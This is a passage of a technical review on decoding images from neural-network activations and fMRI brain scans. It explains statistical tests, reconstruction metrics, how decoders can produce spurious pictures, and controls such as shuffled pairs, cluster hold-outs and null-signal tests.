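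They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether chance could explain this. The test takes the difference between the two encoders' scores on each photograph, ranks the differences by size, and compares the sum of the ranks favouring one encoder with the sum favouring the other. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the encoders were equally good.

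| Input size | Scored with CLIP | Scored with SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹³ |
| 256 × 256 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰³ |
| 384 × 384 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 512 × 512 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹¹ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶⁴ |

They also ran a bootstrap test, which redrew the sample of photographs 100,000 times to see how much the result varies. The p-value was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for 384 pixels with the SigLIP2 scorer and less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ in every other case. Counting results from 100,000 redraws can't establish a p-value much below 10⁻⁵, so the smaller values must rest on some further assumption, though the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

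These p-values don't show how large the advantage is, because with enough photographs even a tiny but consistent difference becomes significant. The paper gives the average similarities only as bars in a chart. It doesn't report a baseline or the pixel error on held-out photographs, although the decoders were trained to minimize pixel error.

Scoring with SigLIP2 is partly circular. In the two-pixel example, where h is the sum of the pixels, suppose the photograph is (1,0) and the decoder returns (0,1). Both pixels are wrong, but a scorer that also computes the sum gets 1 for both images and rates the reconstruction as perfect. Similarly, a SigLIP2 scorer may miss the details that the SigLIP2 encoder discards, so SigLIP may not score higher for keeping them.

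Using CLIP as a scorer partly addresses this problem, since neither encoder is CLIP. But CLIP was also trained to match images with captions, so it may miss some of the same things as both encoders. If the SigLIP2 scorer were biased towards its own family, the evidence for SigLIP2 should be stronger with that scorer than with the CLIP scorer, but in the table it is weaker at three of the four sizes. Such bias therefore probably doesn't explain the result, though pixel error or SSIM would have been a more independent check.

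The researchers also ranked other encoders, including SAM, which takes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and returns 4,096 grid positions, compared with 196 for their CLIP models. Encoders with larger inputs tended to do better, so the ranking reflects activation size as well as training. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, which appears to present the same study, now calls reconstruction quality a "proxy" for retained information instead of a direct measure.

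A separate experiment gives better evidence that the decoded colours come from the activations. Allakhverdov and colleagues used 1,024 photographs to fit a matrix that turns a photograph's activations into those of the same photograph with red and blue swapped. They applied it to the activations of photographs that neither the matrix nor the decoder had trained on, and the decoded pictures had red and blue swapped. As with the blue apple, the decoder prior is unlikely to have produced such colours. They fitted another matrix to turn the activations of greyscale photographs into those of colour ones. It worked well on skin, trees, grass and sky, but their colours are predictable, so the matrix itself could have supplied them.

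### Before and after a projector

Vision-language models such as LLaVA send the vision encoder's activations through a projector, a small network that converts them into the language model's input format. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, tried to measure how much visual information this step loses. In one test, they trained a network to convert LLaVA's activations into inputs for the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The pixel error was 0.2128 with activations from before the projector and 0.2443 with activations from after it.

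The mean squared error is 15 percent, or 0.6 dB, higher after the projector than before it. An increase is expected, because the projector computes its output only from the encoder's activations, and by the data-processing inequality an ideal decoder can't do better after the projector than before it. The experiment could only show how much is lost, and the reconstructions are too poor for that. Li and colleagues don't state the pixel scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, both errors are close to 0.25, the highest error a plain mid-grey picture can have. If it runs from −1 to 1, as is usual for Stable Diffusion, the errors correspond to 0.053 and 0.061 on the 0 to 1 scale, about what the mean image would score if the pixels' standard deviation were 0.25. Li and colleagues caution that the result depends on how expressive the image decoder is, and they call the test inconclusive.

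Their main method trains a network to reconstruct the activations before the projector, rather than pixels, from the activations after it. The error again depends on the choice of network. On photographs from one dataset, a network with 27 million parameters had an error of 0.050 for LLaVA, a deeper one with 39 million had 0.064, and a transformer with 40 million had 0.237. All three used the same activations, so most of the transformer's error must come from the transformer itself.

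The result for another model, Qwen2.5-VL, shows why a baseline is needed. Li and colleagues standardised the activations, so a network that always returned the mean would have an error of about 1. The error for Qwen2.5-VL was 1.069 on all five image collections, so the reconstruction network had probably learned almost nothing. But the projector had not erased the image. When the researchers used the activations to search for similar bird photographs, the share of searches with a match among the top five results rose from 12 percent before the projector to 26 percent after it. The projector can't have added information about the photograph, so it must have put the existing information into a form that suits this kind of search.

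The comparisons within a single model are more convincing. For LLaVA and a third model, Idefics2, COCO photographs with a larger reconstruction error tended to get worse captions, though the correlations were weak (−0.08 and −0.21).

### The best current reconstructions

The most accurate reconstructions from frozen encoders now come from research on image generation. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a representation autoencoder, which pairs a frozen encoder with a trained decoder. Researchers then train a diffusion model to generate new activations, which the decoder converts into pictures. Decoding an existing image's activations requires only the encoder and decoder.

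*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the design and reported an rFID of 0.49 with the encoder DINOv2. On this measure, its reconstructions beat those of Stable Diffusion's own autoencoder, whose encoder was trained for reconstruction. The decoder again affected the score, with an rFID of 0.58 for a small decoder and 0.50 for a larger one.

A decoder can have a good rFID and still make large errors on individual images. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an rFID of 0.60 for a standard representation autoencoder, but a PSNR of only 18.93 dB. A typical pixel is then off by about 29 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The standard design decodes only the encoder's last layer. Adding up the activations of 23 layers of DINOv3-L, a newer encoder, raised the PSNR to 27.03 dB,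 an error of about 11 brightness levels, and lowered the rFID to 0.18.

This is a large improvement, but the decoder now uses activations from several of the encoder's layers instead of only the last. The result shows that these layers together preserve far more of the image than a decoder can extract from the last one alone. It doesn't show that the last layer contains this detail, so the lower figure is still the better measure of what reaches the end of the encoder.

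Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, kept the same 23 layers and changed only the decoder's training. Their method, FuseReg, gives the decoder the average of a random subset of the layers at each training step, dropping each layer with 95 percent probability. At test time, the decoder receives the average of all 23. They tested FuseReg on 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

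| Decoder | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | rFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.04 dB | 0.806 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| FuseReg | 27.52 dB | 0.826 | 0.088 | 0.42 |

FuseReg improved all three measures that compare each reconstruction with its original photograph, but it more than doubled the rFID. Someone choosing by rFID alone would therefore pick the decoder whose individual reconstructions are less accurate. Both decoders receive identical activations, so none of these differences can come from the information in h.

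Du and colleagues also left single layers out of the average at test time. Without one of the early layers, the standard decoder lost up to 3 dB, enough to double the squared error, while the FuseReg decoder lost less than 0.5 dB. The early layers contribute the most detail, but FuseReg's small loss shows that most of what the standard decoder lost was still in the remaining layers. The standard decoder had trained only on the exact average of all 23 layers, so it failed to extract the detail when that average changed slightly. Testing on held-out photographs did not expose this failure, because their activations were also averaged over all 23 layers.

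## Images reconstructed from brain scans, a case where held-out accuracy misled

Held-out tests missed a more serious failure in research on brain scans. In 2023, two groups published realistic pictures decoded from the brain activity of people looking at photographs, and their decoders did well on photographs outside the training set. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues tested both decoders in other ways in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024, published in *Neural Networks* in 2025). They concluded that the pictures were largely a guess at the photograph's category, with details that an image generator had made up.

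### From a scan to a picture

The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. Each scan is a list of numbers, one per voxel (a small block of brain tissue). *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) divides the usual method into two parts. A translator converts the scan b into an estimate ĥ of the activations that the photograph the person viewed would produce in an artificial network, such as CLIP. A generator g then draws a picture, g(ĥ). The generator is a visual decoder that receives an estimated activation instead of a real one.

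Decoding a brain differs from decoding a network in several ways. A network with fixed weights gives the same activation every time it processes a photograph, whereas brain scans are noisy, so researchers often average several scans taken while a volunteer views the same photograph. They also have few examples to train on. *Perception Activator* (2025) reports 8,859 training images, each shown one to three times, for one volunteer in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a large and widely used collection. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained their network decoder on 115,000 photographs and could have computed activations for many more. fMRI also records only a coarse summary of brain activity, and researchers can't edit that activity and rerun the brain as they can with a network.

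So a failure on brain scans doesn't show that decoders of network activations fail too. But a generator can turn a wrong estimate from either source into a convincing picture, so the same tests are useful for both.

### Good results on one dataset, poor results on another

The two decoders are Takagi and Nishimoto's, from *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both use linear regression to predict two kinds of features from a scan. Autoencoder features produce a rough first image, and CLIP features then guide a diffusion model that redraws it. Some of the CLIP features encode captions that people wrote for the photograph. The decoders use these captions only during training, and at test time they predict the caption features from the scan.

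Shirakawa and colleagues compared both text-guided decoders with iCNN, an older method from their own laboratory. iCNN predicts the activations of the image classifier VGG19, then searches for an image that would produce them. On the NSD, all three methods captured the main content of the test photographs, and Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout too.

They then switched to Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from its training set. It also contains artificial images, such as geometric shapes, that appear only in the test set. The text-guided decoders still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the test images much less. Even simple shapes came out as realistic images quite unlike the originals. iCNN's reconstructions stayed faithful on both datasets.

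The datasets differ in more than category overlap, though. Deeprecon has roughly 8,000 scans per person, compared with 30,000 in the NSD, and Shirakawa and colleagues had to pay crowd workers to write its captions. They used one volunteer from each dataset and compared the pictures by eye. iCNN's success suggests that the Deeprecon scans contained enough information, but the same laboratory collected Deeprecon for the study that introduced iCNN. The tests Shirakawa and colleagues ran within the NSD avoid these problems.

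### About forty kinds of photograph

To see how varied the NSD is, Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of its captions using UMAP, which places similar items near each other on a plane. The photographs formed about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs. The number of clusters was judged by eye, and UMAP can exaggerate gaps between groups, but a comparison using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, also showed a strong overlap, with training photographs that closely matched the test photographs in layout as well as subject.

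A decoder could therefore do well by recognising the cluster and drawing a typical member. To test whether the translators extracted anything more specific, the researchers tried to use the predicted features to pick out the test photograph from a set that also contained all 8,859 training photographs. Brain-Diffuser's predicted CLIP features almost never identified it correctly. iCNN's features did moderately well at intermediate layers of VGG19.

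This test is harsh because even a training photograph almost identical to the test photograph counts as a wrong answer. A score near zero shows that the translator couldn't reliably distinguish a new photograph from similar ones it had trained on, but the predicted CLIP features may still have contained some information about the test photograph.

The cluster hold-out tested whether the translator could handle subject matter absent from its training set. Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster of photographs, such as skiing, from the training set before predicting features for photographs in that cluster. They also trained a comparison translator on the same number of photographs without excluding any cluster. Then they checked which of the 40 clusters had average features most like each prediction, so chance accuracy was 2.5 percent. Removing the cluster lowered accuracy substantially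 in every case, often to 0 percent. Neither the size of the training set nor a change of dataset can explain this drop.

Pairwise identification often stayed above chance for the same predictions. Suppose a translator has never trained on zebras and predicts the features of a giraffe instead. The prediction is wrong, but it is still closer to a zebra than to an airplane or a pizza, so it wins most of its comparisons. In the earlier example with ten categories, the decoder always recognised the category. If it instead chooses correctly between k equally common categories with probability q, and still guesses within them, its expected accuracy is

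0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

With 40 categories and q = 0.8, this still gives 79 percent.

Shirakawa and colleagues warn that other datasets may have the same weakness. One study of electrical brain recordings used 2,000 images from 40 categories, with the same categories in training and testing. In a well-known set of film clips, 37 of the 48 test scenes contained frames nearly identical to training frames.

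### Output dimension collapse

The mathematics of linear regression helps to explain why the translator fails on new subjects. Let each row of the matrix X be a training scan, and let the same row of Y hold the features yᵢ of the corresponding photograph. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength λ on large weights, has the solution

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. For a new scan b, the predicted features are

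ĥ = Wᵀb = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹b

If m stands for X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹b, which is a list of one number per training photograph, this becomes

ĥ = Yᵀm = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ

The prediction is always a weighted sum of the training photographs' features. The new scan changes only the weights, so the prediction stays within the span of those features, the set of all their weighted sums. Shirakawa and colleagues call this confinement "output dimension collapse".

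For example, suppose there are three features, for dog, car and pizza, and the scan records them perfectly, so that b equals the true features. The training set has one photograph of a dog, (1, 0, 0), and one of a car, (0, 1, 0). A new photograph of a pizza has the features (0.2, 0.1, 1). With λ close to zero, the weights are about 0.2 and 0.1, and the prediction is

0.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.2, 0.1, 0)

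The predicted pizza feature is zero, and would be for any scan, because this translator had no way to extract the feature, even though the scan contained it exactly. The prediction is more similar to the training photograph of the dog than to the other one, so a generator might well draw a dog.

Adding a training photograph of a dog beside a pizza, (1, 0, 1), solves the problem. The weights are now −0.8, 0.1 and 1:

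−0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 1) = (0.2, 0.1, 1)

The prediction is correct, although no training photograph shows a pizza alone. Another thousand copies of the dog photograph would not have helped.

This exact limit doesn't fully explain the failure, because photographs within a cluster differ slightly, and thousands of them can span thousands of dimensions. Noise makes the practical limit tighter. In the simplest case, where each feature has its own noisy measurement, regression multiplies the feature's measured deviation from the training average by v/(v + s), where v is the feature's variance across the training photographs and s is the variance of the noise. With s = 0.25, a true deviation of 1 comes out as about 0.04 if v = 0.01, and as 0.8 if v = 1. A translator trained on photographs that hardly vary in some feature will therefore shrink that feature's deviations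 in a new scan almost to zero.

Shirakawa and colleagues studied the problem in a simulation. They generated clusters of artificial features, mixed the features linearly to make artificial brain activity, added noise, and trained a ridge regression model on 500,000 samples. With few training clusters, the model identified samples from familiar clusters perfectly but never identified a new one. With more clusters and the same number of samples, accuracy on the new cluster rose to match accuracy on familiar ones.

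The number of clusters needed to pass 50 percent accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, rather than exponentially, as it would have if the training data had to fill the whole feature space. This is encouraging for anyone collecting a dataset. But ridge regression had an advantage because the artificial brain activity was a linear function of the features, so varied training photographs may help less with real scans.

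The derivation also assumes that the translator uses the same voxels to predict every feature. Suppose two features always match in training, with the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each has its own voxel. For a new photograph with features (1, 0), a translator that uses both voxels to predict each feature returns about (0.5, 0.5), because its two predictions must be equal. A translator that predicts each feature only from that feature's voxel can return (1, 0).

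Kamitani and colleagues describe an early success with separate decoders of this kind. In 2008, Miyawaki and colleagues trained local decoders on 440 random black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 squares, and reconstructed letters and shapes that were not among them. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, 2025) analyses when selecting voxels in this way reduces the error with few training samples. It also introduces a "best prediction" diagnostic that doesn't need any brain activity. The training features alone determine the span, so researchers can check how close any prediction could come to a test photograph's true features before they scan anyone.

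The same algebra applies to a ridge regression from a network's activations to the inputs of an image generator. A researcher can collect far more training pairs from a network than from brain scans, but the images in those pairs still have to cover enough different subjects.

### Choosing the best of five pictures

For the pictures in their paper, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test photograph and showed the one most similar to it. Choosing that image required the photograph, so the choice added information that didn't come from the scan.

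Shirakawa and colleagues tested the effect with shuffled scans. They put the test scans in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel, then shuffled each column separately. Each voxel kept its usual range of values, but the pattern across voxels no longer corresponded to any photograph. The decoder still produced some convincing matches when the researchers kept the best of five pictures.

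A rough calculation suggests how this can happen. If each picture belonged at random to one of 40 equally common clusters, a single picture would match the test photograph's cluster 2.5 percent of the time, and at least one of five would match 12 percent of the time. A figure that showed only those matches would look impressive. Shirakawa and colleagues also present examples without a success rate, so their experiment shows that convincing pictures can arise without any signal, but not how often.

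The selection affected the pictures readers saw more than it affected the reported accuracy, because Takagi and Nishimoto averaged similarity over all five images in their numerical evaluation. In a follow-up report later in 2023, they generated five images and picked three at random. The Brain-Diffuser paper didn't select pictures this way.

### The recovery check

The recovery check tests the generator without brain data. Researchers compute the true features f(x) of a photograph x, give them to the generator, and compare its output, g(f(x)), with x. If the generator can't reproduce the photograph from its true features, better scans or a better translator can't make the method work.

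Both text-guided decoders failed this check. Their pictures showed the right kind of subject but didn't closely resemble the photographs, while iCNN's did. When Shirakawa and colleagues tested Brain-Diffuser's components separately, the autoencoder features that produce its first rough image gave a close likeness, but the pictures the diffusion model generated from CLIP features clearly differed from the originals. So the second stage, which makes the pictures realistic, can also make them less like what the person saw.

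For a decoder of a vision encoder, an ordinary held-out test is already a recovery check, because the decoder receives true activations. The recovery check becomes a separate test when another component, such as a translator for brain scans or an adapter from another network, estimates the generator's input. The cluster hold-out shows that a generator can pass the recovery check and still receive poor estimates.

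The check also depends on the generator's prior. Using VGG19, Shirakawa and colleagues recovered images reasonably well from around layer 11 when they adjusted the pixels directly, and from layer 15 when they used a generator trained on natural images. The activations were the same in both cases. The stronger prior may have helped the search use information in the activations, or it may have filled in likely details.

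Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why realistic pictures persuaded people. Suppose 10 percent of decoded pictures are accurate, and all of these look realistic. If only 2 percent of the inaccurate ones look realistic, 85 percent of the realistic pictures are accurate. If a modern generator makes 90 percent of the inaccurate ones look realistic, that share falls to 11 percent. Realism used to be good evidence of accuracy because it was hard to produce without decoding the scan well.

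A real gain in measured accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a decoder extracts more from the brain. Mayo, Wang and colleagues list three other possible causes in *BrainBits*. The method may have learned more about which images the experiment uses, become better at generating images in general, or exploited a weakness in the accuracy measures.

### Later tests with withheld subjects

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, applied the idea of the cluster hold-out to Brain-Diffuser and two newer decoders, MindEye2 and Brain-IT. They used data from four NSD volunteers and withheld one of twelve broad categories, such as animals, at a time. They removed every photograph containing that category from the training data of the volunteer they were testing. This rule was stricter than a cluster hold-out, which can leave in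 photographs where the withheld subject appears only in the background.

They also measured object recall by running object detectors on the decoded pictures. If the photograph showed a zebra, the decoded picture had to contain one. In the table, "seen" means the category was in the volunteer's training data.

| Decoder | Pairwise accuracy (CLIP), seen | Pairwise accuracy (CLIP), withheld | Object recall, seen | Object recall, withheld |
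|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 91.7% | 82.5% | 33.0% | 7.3% |
| MindEye2 | 93.0% | 83.5% | 44.3% | 9.6% |
| Brain-IT | 95.0% | 91.9% | 49.5% | 31.2% |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost only about 9 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, but nearly four-fifths of their object recall. Someone who looked only at the pairwise scores would think both decoders handled images from a withheld category fairly well. MindEye2 failed even though its earlier training included scans of other volunteers viewing images from that category.

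Brain-IT kept about 63 percent of its recall, so it fits the description of classification plus invention less well. MindEye2 and Brain-IT are both nonlinear, and both did worse on withheld categories, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to linear translators. Shirakawa and colleagues had expected this, but their derivation didn't cover nonlinear translators.

Kim and colleagues then made synthetic scans to replace the missing training data. They trained a brain encoder, which predicts a scan from an image, and ran it on photographs of the withheld category. The encoder hadn't been trained on any of the volunteer's scans of that category either. Training the decoders on these extra pairs of images and synthetic scans raised object recall on the withheld categories to 27.3 percent for Brain-Diffuser, 28.8 percent for MindEye2 and 38.6 percent for Brain-IT. The gain depended on matching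 the synthetic scans with the right images of the withheld category, so extra data alone doesn't explain it. This supports the view that the decoders had failed largely because their training data didn't cover the category.

Most decoders train on scans of people looking at something, so imagined images are another departure from the training data. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) compared five decoders' published results on tests in which people choose the image that matches a reconstruction. Accuracy was between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined images than for seen ones, and the ranking of the decoders changed. They caution that the comparison wasn't controlled. Even so, the ranking of decoders on seen photographs may be a poor guide to which one works best on imagined images.

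## Spurious readings and the controls that expose them

A spurious reading fits the training photographs, and often the test photographs too, even though its content did not come from the activation h. The failures with brain scans had several causes at once. A control that exposes one cause can miss the others, so it helps to separate them.

| Cause | What the decoder does | Control | Sign of a spurious reading |
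|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pairs | Stores its training photographs and looks them up | Retrain on randomly re-paired activations and photographs | The retrained decoder fits its training pairs about as well |
| Correlated cue | Extracts one property and draws another that usually accompanies it | Test on photographs where the two come apart | Accuracy collapses on those photographs |
| Decoder prior | Draws what is typical, whatever h contains | Give the finished decoder a mismatched activation | The picture scores about as well as before |

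### Memorised pairs

To test for memorisation, researchers can shuffle the training photographs, so that each activation is paired with a random one, and retrain the decoder from scratch. The shuffled pairs contain no relationship to learn, so if the new decoder still reproduces its training photographs, it must have memorised them. The original decoder has the same size and training, so it could have memorised its photographs too, and its accuracy on them is no evidence that it extracts anything from h.

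When a decoder is trained on shuffled pairs of activations and photographs, its score on held-out photographs shows how well it can do just by learning what photographs look like. A regression decoder that can't memorise the shuffled pairs returns the mean training image, and a sampler returns realistic photographs of random subjects. The decoder trained on the correct pairs has to beat these scores.

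Training the decoder on shuffled pairs of activations and photographs doesn't detect near-duplicates of training photographs in the test set. A decoder that has memorised its training set reproduces those test photographs almost perfectly after training on the correct pairs, but returns unrelated photographs after training on shuffled ones. The large gap in accuracy looks like evidence that the decoder reconstructs images from the activations.

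### Correlated cues

Suppose that 95 percent of kitchens contain a kettle. One decoder extracts only the fact that the scene is a kitchen, and draws a kettle in every kitchen. It is right in 95 percent of held-out kitchens, but wrong in every kitchen without a kettle. A second decoder extracts the kettle itself and is right 90 percent of the time whether or not there is one, so it scores lower than the first on ordinary held-out kitchens.

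The table shows how often each decoder is right about the kettle. In the last two rows, the decoder receives the activation from a different photograph, but the test still compares its picture with the original kitchen. Gardens in this example never contain kettles.

| Test | Extracts only "kitchen" | Extracts the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out kitchens | 95% | 90% |
| Held-out kitchens without a kettle | 0% | 90% |
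| Activation from a random garden | 5% | 14% |
| Activation from another random kitchen | 95% | 82% |

The first decoder uses h only to recognise a kitchen, though its drop from 95 to 5 percent with a garden's activation makes it look highly dependent on h. Its score doesn't change with another kitchen's activation, so it extracts nothing about the kettle in this particular kitchen. With another kitchen's activation, the second decoder drops only from 90 to 82 percent, because almost any kitchen gives the right answer.

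The difference is much clearer if half the test kitchens have no kettle. The first decoder then scores 50 percent whether it gets the right activation or one from another kitchen. The second decoder's score drops from 90 percent with the right activation to 50 percent with one from another kitchen.

Researchers can break a correlation by collecting unusual photographs or by editing ordinary ones. The recoloured apple and giraffe described earlier were tests of this kind. A failure alone doesn't show whether the usual answer came from the target network or the decoder. If removing the kettle from a photograph leaves h unchanged, the target network has discarded the kettle. If h changes and the decoded picture still shows a kettle, the decoder has failed to use the difference.

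This kind of test also covers only the correlations that someone has thought to test. A decoder that passes the kettle test may still infer the colour of the tiles from the style of the cupboards.

### The decoder prior

A decoder that relies on its prior draws much the same thing whatever activation it receives. The null-signal control measures this by running the finished decoder on activations that contain no information about the target photograph. Zhang and colleagues propose a version for imagined images decoded from brain scans, and the same calculation works for a network's activations. If S(h) is the average score with the right activations and S(h′) the average with mismatched ones, the drop is

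D = S(h) − S(h′)

They also divide D by S(h) − S₀, where S₀ is the chance score, to get the share of the above-chance score that depends on having the right activation. Everything except the activation must stay the same, including the random numbers the generator starts from.

The choice of mismatched activation matters as much here as it did for the kettle. The decoder in the earlier example extracts only a photograph's category, and with ten equal categories its pairwise score is 95 percent. When it is given activations from random other photographs, the score falls to 50 percent, which is chance. D is then 45 points and the share is 1, so the result appears perfect even though the decoder extracts only the category. When the activations come from other photographs in the same category, the score stays at 95 percent, and D and the share are both 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for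 results with both kinds of mismatched activation.

Retraining on shuffled labels is a different test from the null-signal control. It produces a new decoder and shows what that kind of training can achieve without real pairs. The null-signal control keeps the decoder under test and changes only its input.

A mismatched activation, taken from another photograph, is usually a better null signal than a list of zeros because it has the usual format and range of values. Zeros may be unlike anything the decoder received in training, so the decoder could produce a meaningless image from them and still rely on its prior for every real activation.

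The same idea can improve tests in which people judge pictures. In two studies that Zhang and colleagues review, raters chose between a picture decoded from the correct brain activity and one that the same decoder produced from different activity. Both pictures share the generator's style, so neither has an advantage in realism.

A drop within a category still doesn't prove that every detail in the picture came from h. If a decoder extracts the colour of a car and invents its shape, the colour alone can produce the drop. In one imagery dataset, a letter stayed on the screen to tell volunteers which image to imagine, so a decoder trained on those scans could also pass the control by recognising the response to the letter. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not yet validated their measure on independent data.

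Few studies report such a control. Zhang and colleagues checked ten studies of mental imagery and found that only one reported a corresponding null result in a form that could be checked, while five reported partial versions. The study with the checkable result classified imagined objects from electrical brain recordings and didn't produce pictures.

### How much a convincing picture proves

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, turn the earlier argument about realistic pictures from brain scans into a likelihood ratio, which researchers can calculate for any test. Let T mean that the picture contains information from the signal it claims to show, and C that the picture passes some test. The ratio is

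R = P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a decoded picture is genuine by R, the pass rate of genuine pictures divided by the pass rate of spurious ones. If spurious pictures pass as often as genuine ones, R = 1 and passing leaves the odds unchanged, even if every genuine picture passes.

In an illustrative example, 95 percent of genuine pictures look realistic, but so do 90 percent of spurious ones, so R, the ratio of the two rates, is only 1.06. A second test uses the picture to identify the true photograph among 100 candidates. If genuine pictures pass 90 percent of the time and spurious ones 1 percent, R is 90. For a picture with a 10 percent chance of being genuine, passing the identification test would raise that chance to 91 percent, whereas looking realistic would hardly change it.

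Realism is weak evidence of accurate decoding, even across many pictures. Twenty realistic pictures would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3 if they were independent pieces of evidence, but they aren't independent, because the same generator made them all look realistic.

The ratio of 90 depends on spurious pictures passing only 1 percent of the time. Several things can raise that rate, including an easy set of candidates. If the candidates fall into ten equal categories, a decoder that extracts only the category passes 10 percent of the time, so a pass has a ratio of only 9 as evidence of anything beyond the category.

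Keeping the best of several attempts, as Takagi and Nishimoto did for their published pictures, is another. If γ is the chance that one spurious picture passes, the chance that at least one of m independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ

If each picture from a decoder without any signal has a 1 percent chance of passing (γ = 0.01), keeping the best of five raises the chance of a pass to 4.9 percent. Genuine pictures then pass almost every time, so R, the ratio of the two pass rates, is about 20. After 69 pictures, a decoder without any signal is more likely than not to have produced at least one success.

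Leaked test data has a similar effect. Suppose a share a of the test cases has leaked and a spurious picture passes in those cases with probability r. The overall chance for one attempt becomes

(1 − a)γ + ar

If a tenth of the cases have leaked and r is 0.9, this is 9.9 percent and R falls from 90 to about 9.

Scoring a decoder with the same features it uses can also inflate the result. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite their laboratory's reanalysis of another group's brain-decoding study. Pictures made only from decoded CLIP features differed substantially from the target images, but still reached about 75 percent in pairwise identification when scored with CLIP. Their score by pixel correlation, which doesn't use CLIP, was near chance.

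Researchers should measure how often spurious pictures pass validation instead of assuming a rate. To do this, they should run the whole procedure, including any selection, on a null signal such as mismatched activations. If they keep the best of five pictures for real activations, they should also keep the best of five for mismatched ones. A control that checks only single pictures would underestimate how often the procedure produces false successes.

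They also acknowledge that a clean null signal isn't always possible, and that the measured rate applies only to the kind of null signal used. In the kettle example, the same decoder has a completely different rate when the null activations come from gardens than when they come from other kitchens.

### Blurred faces from a language model

In *Do You Remember?*, Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) first took some blurred faces as evidence of what a language model preserves, but later concluded that the faces came from their decoder's prior. Their system turns a picture of a face into 1,024 codes, and each code into an embedding of 3,584 numbers. The embeddings go into Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write skin analyses. A diffusion decoder then tries to reconstruct the face from the model's activations at the same 1,024 positions.

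The first pictures showed a facial outline, the position of the neck and an overall skin tone. The researchers initially concluded that the model had kept the structure of the face and lost the details. Later they found that the decoder drew clear faces from the embeddings taken before the language model, but produced pure noise from the activations taken after it. They concluded that these activations contain "approximately zero recoverable visual information".

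This conclusion depends first on whether the decoder was trained on the activations. The abstract refers to "the same Diffusion Decoder", which could mean that the decoder was trained on embeddings and then given activations instead. In that case noise would be unsurprising, because a network often fails on inputs in an unfamiliar format, whatever information they contain.

Yu and colleagues appear to have trained a separate decoder on the activations, which makes the comparison fairer. They describe keeping the decoder's architecture, training procedure, data and settings the same and varying only the source. They later mention a decoder that trained with this design and these settings but still could not recover faces from the activations.

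The experiment shows that one design failed with settings that had worked for embeddings, which doesn't establish that the activations contain zero information. Decoding them might require different scaling or longer training. Yu and colleagues concede that a little visual signal may survive, and Zhou and colleagues read visual evidence from the intermediate layers of other models.

A diffusion decoder trained properly on uninformative activations should still draw realistic faces, because it can learn what faces look like from its training pictures. Those faces would have nothing to do with the input, much as RCDM drew vehicles when it received the activation for a parrot. If the decoder produces noise instead, that suggests something went wrong in training or in generating the pictures.

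The result is also hard to reconcile with the new explanation of the blurred faces. If the decoder's prior was strong enough to draw faces in the first experiment, a similar decoder should have drawn faces in the second. The prior may still explain the blur, but this comparison doesn't establish that. A direct test would be to give the first decoder another person's activations and check whether the blurred face changes, but Yu and colleagues don't report one. They also give no accuracy scores for the pictures decoded from activations, and didn't decode any pictures from the activations of unseen photographs.

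Another of their experiments casts doubt on the set-up. They built a shared memory, a table of numbers averaged from about 99,000 photographs, and trained a decoder to draw faces from it. As they describe it, the table is the same for every face, so it should contain nothing specific to a new photograph, and a decoder that uses the table alone could draw only a typical face.

Yet with the largest table, the pictures decoded for ten unseen photographs matched the originals about as well as those decoded from the photographs' own embeddings (structural similarity of 0.879 with the table and 0.877 with the embeddings). Information about each photograph must have reached the decoder in some other way. The embeddings may have determined which parts of the table the decoder used, or the decoder may have started from a noisy copy of the photograph instead of pure noise.

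If the decoder started from a noisy copy of the target image, the clear faces don't show how much it extracted from the embeddings. Getting noise from the activations would then be even stranger, because the decoder would already have had part of the image. Each experiment needed a null-signal control, which runs the decoder on an input that carries no information about the image. That would have revealed this problem.

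### Pictures that fool the scorer

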